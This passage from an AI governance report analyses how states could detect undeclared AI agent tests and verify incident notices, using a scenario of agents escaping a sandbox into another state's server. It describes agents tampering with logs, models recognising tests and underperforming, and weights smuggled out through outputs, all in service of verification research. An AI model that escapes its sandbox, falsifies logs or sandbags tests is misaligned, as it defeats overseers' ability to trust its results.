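### The odds of catching a three-day test

Suppose State A and State B did agree to a system like Cankaya's, and it examined a random 1% of the hours at every monitored site. The chance that it would examine none of the three-day test's 72 hours is 0.99⁷², or 48.5%, so it would have a 51.5% chance of examining at least one.

Suppose the system covers only 80% of State A's chips, and the test is equally likely to run on any of them. The chance of detection falls to 0.8 × 51.5% = 41%. If the examiners recognise only half of the tests they see, it falls to about 21%. All three inputs are assumptions, since nobody has run such a system.

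Multiplying the numbers also assumes that the three steps are independent, which overstates the inspectors' chance of detecting a hidden test. A government that wanted to hide a test would use the 20% of chips that nobody monitors rather than choose chips at random, and the chance of detection would be zero. The calculation also gives the examiners only one chance to recognize each test. If they instead had a separate 50% chance for each hour of the test they examined, the final figure would be 24%.

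More frequent checks would add little. Examining 4% of the hours would catch about 95% of the tests that ran on monitored chips and that examiners could recognise. But with the same coverage and recognition rate, the overall chance of catching a test would be only 38%, and examining every hour would raise it to no more than 40%. Covering more chips and learning what a test looks like in the records would be better uses of the money.

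A 21% chance of being caught could still worry a state that planned to cheat regularly. Cankaya points out that random checks need to catch a secret cheater only once. Over ten undeclared tests, a 21% chance each time gives about a 90% chance of being caught at least once. But this calculation also assumes that the chance of catching each test is independent of the others. If the state always uses the same unmonitored building, running ten tests there is no riskier than running one. Cankaya also warns that a mismatch in the records may come from a hardware fault, and a state that can plausibly blame a fault has less to fear from being caught.

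### What this means for prior notification

The same system would be far more likely to detect the 90-day training run. If it checked 1% of hours, it would examine the run about 22 times on average, and almost certainly at least once. Monitors can already recognise training quite well in the laboratory. If they recognised 95% of runs, the overall chance of detection would be 76%, even with a fifth of the chips unmonitored. The true chance is probably higher, because 100,000 chips are hard to hide from satellites.

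States could also check a declaration of training by adding up the chip hours used by a data centre's declared work. If the data centre has 100,000 chips and the declared work accounts for nearly all their hours, the remaining hours would be too few for a second large training run but enough for dozens of tests. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judge that states can't yet verify rules on what data centres compute but could probably do so after five years of serious effort. They are less confident about detecting emergencies in computing, which they rate only as "maybe" possible after those five years.

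A rule that required notice of every risky test would therefore depend mostly on trust. In the simple model used earlier, a 21% chance of being caught is too low to make a state send a full prior notice, but just enough to make it send a very short notice that reveals little. The real chance today is lower, because no two governments have agreed to any such monitoring.

Negotiators who want a promise that others can check should start with large training runs. State A would declare that a company was training a model above an agreed size, and State B would then know that tests were likely to follow. State B would not learn the date of the three-day test, but it could ask what precautions the company planned to take. Prior notices of the tests themselves could be voluntary at first, or limited to the narrow set of conditions in the model wording. If they are compulsory, the text should require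 developers to keep their test records, so that others can discover an undeclared test later.

Incident notification depends much less on detecting undeclared tests. State B can notice an intruder on its own servers without knowing how many tests State A runs. Governments with little money for verification would therefore gain more from better monitoring of their own networks than from satellite pictures of other countries' data centres.

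### Secret military sites

Almost every method works worse at a military site. The state can refuse entry to inspectors, choose a small number of vetted staff and punish anyone who talks. A base may also have its own power supply. Harack and colleagues rate the chances of verifying rules on AI-enabled weapons as very limited today and still limited after five years of work. That leaves detection to intelligence agencies, which already watch military sites, and to the victims if an AI escapes.

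A state might also build a data centre where nobody would look. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a determined government could hide one under the sea, at great cost. The best chance of finding it would be during construction, because few companies make suitable pressure vessels, and the ships that lay power cables can be tracked. The hardware used for large training runs needs frequent repairs, which are extremely difficult underwater, so an old mine or an excavated cavern would be much more practical.

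A state would have little reason to hide a test in a mine, because its armed forces could run 1,200 agents for three days on computers they already have. A short test also leaves less time for anything to break. Exempting military tests from prior notification, as the model wording does, therefore gives up little that other states could have checked. But a government might move a company's most sensitive tests onto a base to bring them within the exemption. State B might find out from the company's staff, who would be easier to reach than soldiers.

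### Openly released models

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, remove the safeguards and test the result without the developer knowing. Scher and Thiergart point out that monitoring inference requires knowing about every copy of a model. The approach they find promising is to keep the weights in a closely watched data centre, which is impossible once thousands of people have downloaded them.

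A limit on unregistered chips would not help much either. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would allow clusters of up to 16 H100s outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and running them for 72 hours uses 1,152 chip-hours, about 0.0005% of the training run in the example. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) examines the risk that developers will spread forbidden training over several places. Tests are easier to spread out than training, because chips in training must constantly exchange large amounts of data, while separate agents can work with little or no contact.

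With an open model, the state where a test is run may also truly not know about it. The logs would be in that state rather than where the model was made, as with a Chinese model tested in California. But if a small security firm in State A rented a few chips and let an agent escape into State B, State A's government might first learn of the test from State B.

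## Checking that a notice is true without exposing secrets

After State A sends a notice, State B has to decide how much of it to believe. State B can check part of it on the hospital supplier's server, but most of the evidence is in the company's logs, next to secrets that State A has good reason to protect. Researchers have designed several ways to check such records without handing them over. These methods are fairly good at showing what the computers did, but much worse at showing what anyone intended.

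### What could be wrong with a notice

| Subject | How the notice could be false or incomplete | What State B can check alone | What it needs from State A |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system | State A describes a weaker model than the one it ran | Very little | The model's weights and recorded outputs |
| Conditions of the test | State A claims that the safeguards were on or the network was sealed | Nothing | The test plan, settings and wiring |
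| Extent of the incident | State A leaves out a second server | Traces on any computer it thinks to search | Records of all outgoing connections |
| Cause | State A calls a deliberate attack an accident | Which targets the agents chose at home | The agents' instructions, and who gave them |

Baker and colleagues distinguish a false declaration from a truthful one that reveals a breach. State A might truthfully report the escape on the third day and so reveal that it had not announced the test beforehand. State B can find that breach by reading the notice and the treaty, so it needs technical checks only for false declarations.

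An honest government could send a false notice without knowing it, because the agents may have tampered with the logs. So it too has a reason to want someone to check.

### Committing to facts before revealing them

State A may refuse to show its logs this week but agree to show part of them in a month, after the company has repaired its sandbox. State B would worry that somebody might edit them in the meantime. A cryptographic hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file, can address this. The code is always the same for the same file but changes completely if even one character is different, and nobody can work out the file from the code.

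In the three-day test, the procedure could run as follows:

1. The company hashes the model's weights before the test, and each hour's logs while it runs.
2. State A sends the hashes to State B or publishes them, which reveals nothing about the contents.
3. A month later, State B asks about the hour in which the agents entered the supplier's server.
4. State A shows an inspector that hour's log. The inspector hashes it and compares the result with the code State B already has.

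If the codes match, nobody has changed the log since State A sent the hash, and the other hours stay secret. Developers can also link the entries. *AI Identity* (2026) describes logs in which each record refers to the one before it, so altering an entry leaves a sign.

Short facts need extra protection. An ordinary internet address has only about 4.3 billion possible values, so State B could hash them all and see which one matched State A's hash. State A can prevent this by adding a long random number to each fact before hashing it, and keeping the number secret until it opens the record.

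A matching hash does not prove that the log was true or complete when it was hashed. If State A first hashes its logs for the full notice on the fourth day, it has had 44 hours since the agents entered the server to delete lines. An agent could also have falsified the log earlier, or State A could hash a genuine log from a different test.

In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) try to close this gap by hashing the traffic itself and letting the other state pick records to check, as in Cankaya's system for catching undeclared tests. Simple optical splitters would let each side watch the other's equipment, so they wouldn't need a processor that both trusted. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 random picks would have a 96% chance of including at least one false record, however many records there were.

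An intrusion would involve far fewer records. If State A had falsified 10 records out of 10 million, the same random sample of 3,200 would include any of them only 0.3% of the time. State B should therefore ask for every outgoing record from the hours in question instead of a random sample.

Nobody has tested the full design yet. It would also let an operator leak data by hiding it in a model's ordinary answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an operator running a cluster of 200,000 chips at full capacity could smuggle out a one-terabyte model this way in under three days.

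### Running part of the test again

Even an unaltered log doesn't show which model produced it. To find out, an inspector can load the weights that match State A's hash, give the model the same text that an agent received during the test, and compare its output with the recorded command. If the company had used a stronger model instead, the outputs would soon differ.

Running a model twice on the same input rarely gives exactly the same output, however. The software usually picks words partly at random, and chips round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. That can change one word and then everything the agent does afterwards. Baker and colleagues think developers could make exact repeats possible by recording the random choices and fixing the order and precision of the arithmetic. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying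 LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, instead estimate how much harmless variation to expect. They designed their method to catch thieves who hide a model's weights in its answers, but it could also show whether a recorded command plausibly came from the declared model.

A dishonest operator could submit a program designed to fool the inspector. In one example from Baker and colleagues, the program switches to a safer model whenever a question concerns safety. Inspectors can search the code for such tricks, but it is still unclear which checks would be enough.

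A re-run also can't repeat what happened outside the sandbox. On the second day, each command depended on how the supplier's server had replied to the last one, and the inspector can't break into the server again to reproduce those replies. The inspector has to use the recorded replies, which State A might have invented. But the supplier's own log should contain much of the same exchange, so State B can compare the two. Computing time is a smaller obstacle, since re-running 1% of a test that used 86,400 chip-hours would occupy 12 chips for three days.

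### Letting someone look without letting secrets out

Whoever opens the logs or re-runs the model could learn a great deal about both. One way to prevent this is to do the check inside an enclave, a protected part of a chip that runs a program without letting the computer's owner see or change it. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) explains that the chip signs a report containing hashes of the software it has loaded, using a key derived from secret numbers the manufacturer burned into the chip. Each side checks the report before sending in any data, so neither has to rely on the other or on a central referee. The report can also include a hash of the input and output, which ties a particular answer to a particular program, as in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026).

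State A could then submit its secret model, State B could submit secret test questions, and only the score would come out. *Attestable Audits* (2025) applies this method to safety benchmarks. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software.

But both states have to trust the chip that runs the enclave. According to Baker and colleagues, Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's enclaves and related security features. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes enclaves as better suited to limited checks on a single chip than to large training runs. Ansari found no documented enclave service from OpenAI or Anthropic, and Google did not offer one for running Gemini through its cloud platform. States also can't use an enclave to verify a test that has already run outside it.

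Baker and colleagues propose a jointly secured facility for states that don't trust each other's chips. State B would supply and guard the computers, so it would know that they calculated correctly. State A would control everything that left the building. It would bring in the logs and the model, an agreed program would examine them, and only "pass" or "fail" would come out. A hundred of these results carry 100 bits, while a one-terabyte model contains 8 trillion, so nobody could steal the model through them. A rival could still learn what the model can do from a hundred well-chosen questions, so the two states would have to agree on the questions too.

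Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace some of the guards. In such a proof, one side proves a claim about hidden data while revealing nothing beyond the claim. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) explores this approach for AI. The company might prove, without showing its log, that the log contained no other address in State B, but the proof would be worthless if the log was false.

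A neutral third party could also read the records and answer "yes", "no" or "cannot tell" to questions such as these:

- Do the model's weights match the hash that State A sent?
- Did the agents' instructions mention State B or any computer there?
- Did any person direct the agents after they left the practice network?
- Did the agents connect to any other computer in State B?

Baker and colleagues expect states to trust a third party more readily than a rival, but a third party would take longer to set up and would lack a major power's intelligence resources. Human examiners also remember what they read. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack, for example, learned a lot from OpenAI's records in six days. A rival government would want a say in who the examiners were and what they could read.

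| Method | What it could show | Maturity by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hashing logs or weights | Nobody has changed them since | Standard technique, ready to use |
| Hashing all traffic at the cables | The record of traffic is also complete | Design, with a small software simulation |
| Partial re-running | The declared model could have produced the record | Research methods; defences against a cheating state are incomplete |
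| Enclaves | An agreed program examined the secret data | Available on some chips and tried in a pilot; probably not secure against a state |
| Jointly secured facility | The same, without trusting State A's chips | Proposed |
| Neutral examiners | Answers to agreed questions | Possible now, but no international body does this for AI |

For now, the most realistic way to check a notice is to have inspectors work in a guarded room. Scher and Thiergart note that physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready, though it exposes more information to the inspectors.

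### Accident or disguised attack

State A admits where the intrusion came from when it sends a notice, but State B still has to work out whether anyone intended it. Malik and colleagues divide the attribution of a cyber operation into three findings: whose system acted, who deployed it, and whether a commander knew or should have known what it would do. Evidence for one doesn't establish the others. The American indictment over NotPetya relied on reused code and infrastructure, but no public record shows who authorised the program's spread beyond Ukraine.

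State A's word alone proves little, so State B needs evidence that an attacker would find hard to produce. Suppose State B starts with a 20% suspicion of a disguised attack. State A then reveals the agents' instructions, which name only practice targets and match a hash it sent before the intrusion. State B would expect this in 90% of accidents and 30% of disguised attacks, so its suspicion falls to about 8%. If the engineers then give consistent accounts in separate interviews, which State B would expect in 80% of accidents and 40% of disguised attacks, its suspicion falls to about 4%. These hypothetical figures treat the two pieces of evidence as independent.

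Interviews are useful because, as Malik and colleagues argue, a false notice is easy to write but a false story is hard to maintain through repeated questioning, though they know of no direct test of this idea in secret oversight. The choice of targets is also evidence, since agents that tried every address they could reach, including some in State A, look less directed than agents that went only for State B's hospitals. State B can also watch for later use of the stolen files and passwords.

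State A could rebuild the sandbox with the same wrong setting, put a harmless decoy outside it, and run the agents again while neutral examiners watched. If the agents left again without being told to, an accident would be a more plausible explanation. If they stayed inside, State B could conclude little, because agents behave differently from run to run.

Baker and colleagues suggest that when a government reports a violation by a company on its territory, the company may be to blame, but if the government stays silent, it may be complicit. A report is only weak evidence of the government's innocence, since a careful attacker would also report promptly. State A might also be honest but mistaken, if an outsider had hijacked the agents.

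If the evidence remains ambiguous, Baker and colleagues recommend increasingly burdensome steps. State B would first ask for clarification, then for a focused investigation and more intrusive checks. After that, it could demand a temporary shutdown of the computers involved or impose partial penalties. For one server and some copied files, the first two steps should usually be enough.

### When the test result is wrong

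State A may report a test accurately and still mislead State B about the model. Suppose it reports that the model failed to break into any well-defended server. The model may have recognised the test, perhaps from invented company names, unusually tidy tasks or the absence of real users. It might then have refused a task it would otherwise carry out, performed below its ability, or stayed within limits it would cross elsewhere. In that case, the results are weak evidence of the model's ability or of how it behaves outside the test.

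Confidential inspection could make this problem worse, because a sealed facility with a fixed list of questions is a very artificial setting. Re-running the test doesn't help, since the same model given the same inputs should produce the same misleading answer. Scher and Thiergart warn that many important properties of AI systems may remain impossible to verify, even if inspectors can be sure that they have the right model and that its secrets are safe.

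Chance can mislead an honest tester as well. If an agent fails all 200 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, at 95% confidence. Even if each agent's success rate is only 0.1%, there is a 33% chance that at least one of 400 agents will succeed.

A notice should therefore describe what the testers did, including the number of attempts, the tools and the safeguards, and should not say that the model "cannot" do something. If the model later does better, State A should correct the notice, but should not be treated as having lied. Incident notices depend much less on test scores, because an agent that has entered a server is clearly able to do so.

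### How much checking a duty needs

More checking gives State B more confidence but exposes more of State A's secrets. An agreement could include no checking, allow it on request after an incident, or keep recorders and inspectors in place all year.

| | No checking | Checking on request | Standing inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| What State A opens | Nothing beyond the notice | Selected records of one incident | Traffic records and access to its data centres |
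| What it can support | Incident notices that victims can compare with their own records; short, voluntary prior notices | Findings on the extent of an incident, and a reasonable case that it was an accident | Compulsory prior notices, and limits on large training runs |
| Main weakness | State B must take the test conditions and the cause on trust | It fails if the company kept no records | It misses undeclared sites and exposes the most secrets |

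A duty to report incidents is worth having even if the reports can't be checked, because State B can use a server address and a time even when it doubts the rest of the notice. Checking on request suits incidents better, because State A gives up secrets only when something has gone wrong, and it gets a chance to clear itself of suspicion. State B could use requests to fish for secrets, so each request should cover only the reported incident.

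Standing inspection makes more sense for an agreement that restricts AI development, because undetected cheating could bring a large advantage. Scher and colleagues would support the United States and China in verifying compliance independently, despite the risk of leaks. A government that promises only to send warnings has little reason to accept that risk.

A clause for checking on request could read:

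> Each Party shall require developers to keep complete records of covered tests for two years, and to send hashes of them every hour to a body that neither the developer nor the Party controls. If a state concerned by an incident asks, the Party shall within 14 days let neutral examiners compare the relevant records with the hashes and answer agreed questions with "yes", "no" or "cannot tell". The questions shall concern only the reported incident. The examiners shall not disclose anything else they learn.

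Developers have to start sending the hourly hashes before anyone knows that a test will go wrong. The hashes would also show the outside body when a test was running, unless developers sent them all year, using meaningless codes when there was no test. Storage should not be a serious obstacle, since Baker and colleagues estimate that storing the data that goes through a large model costs about 0.01% as much as processing it, or less.
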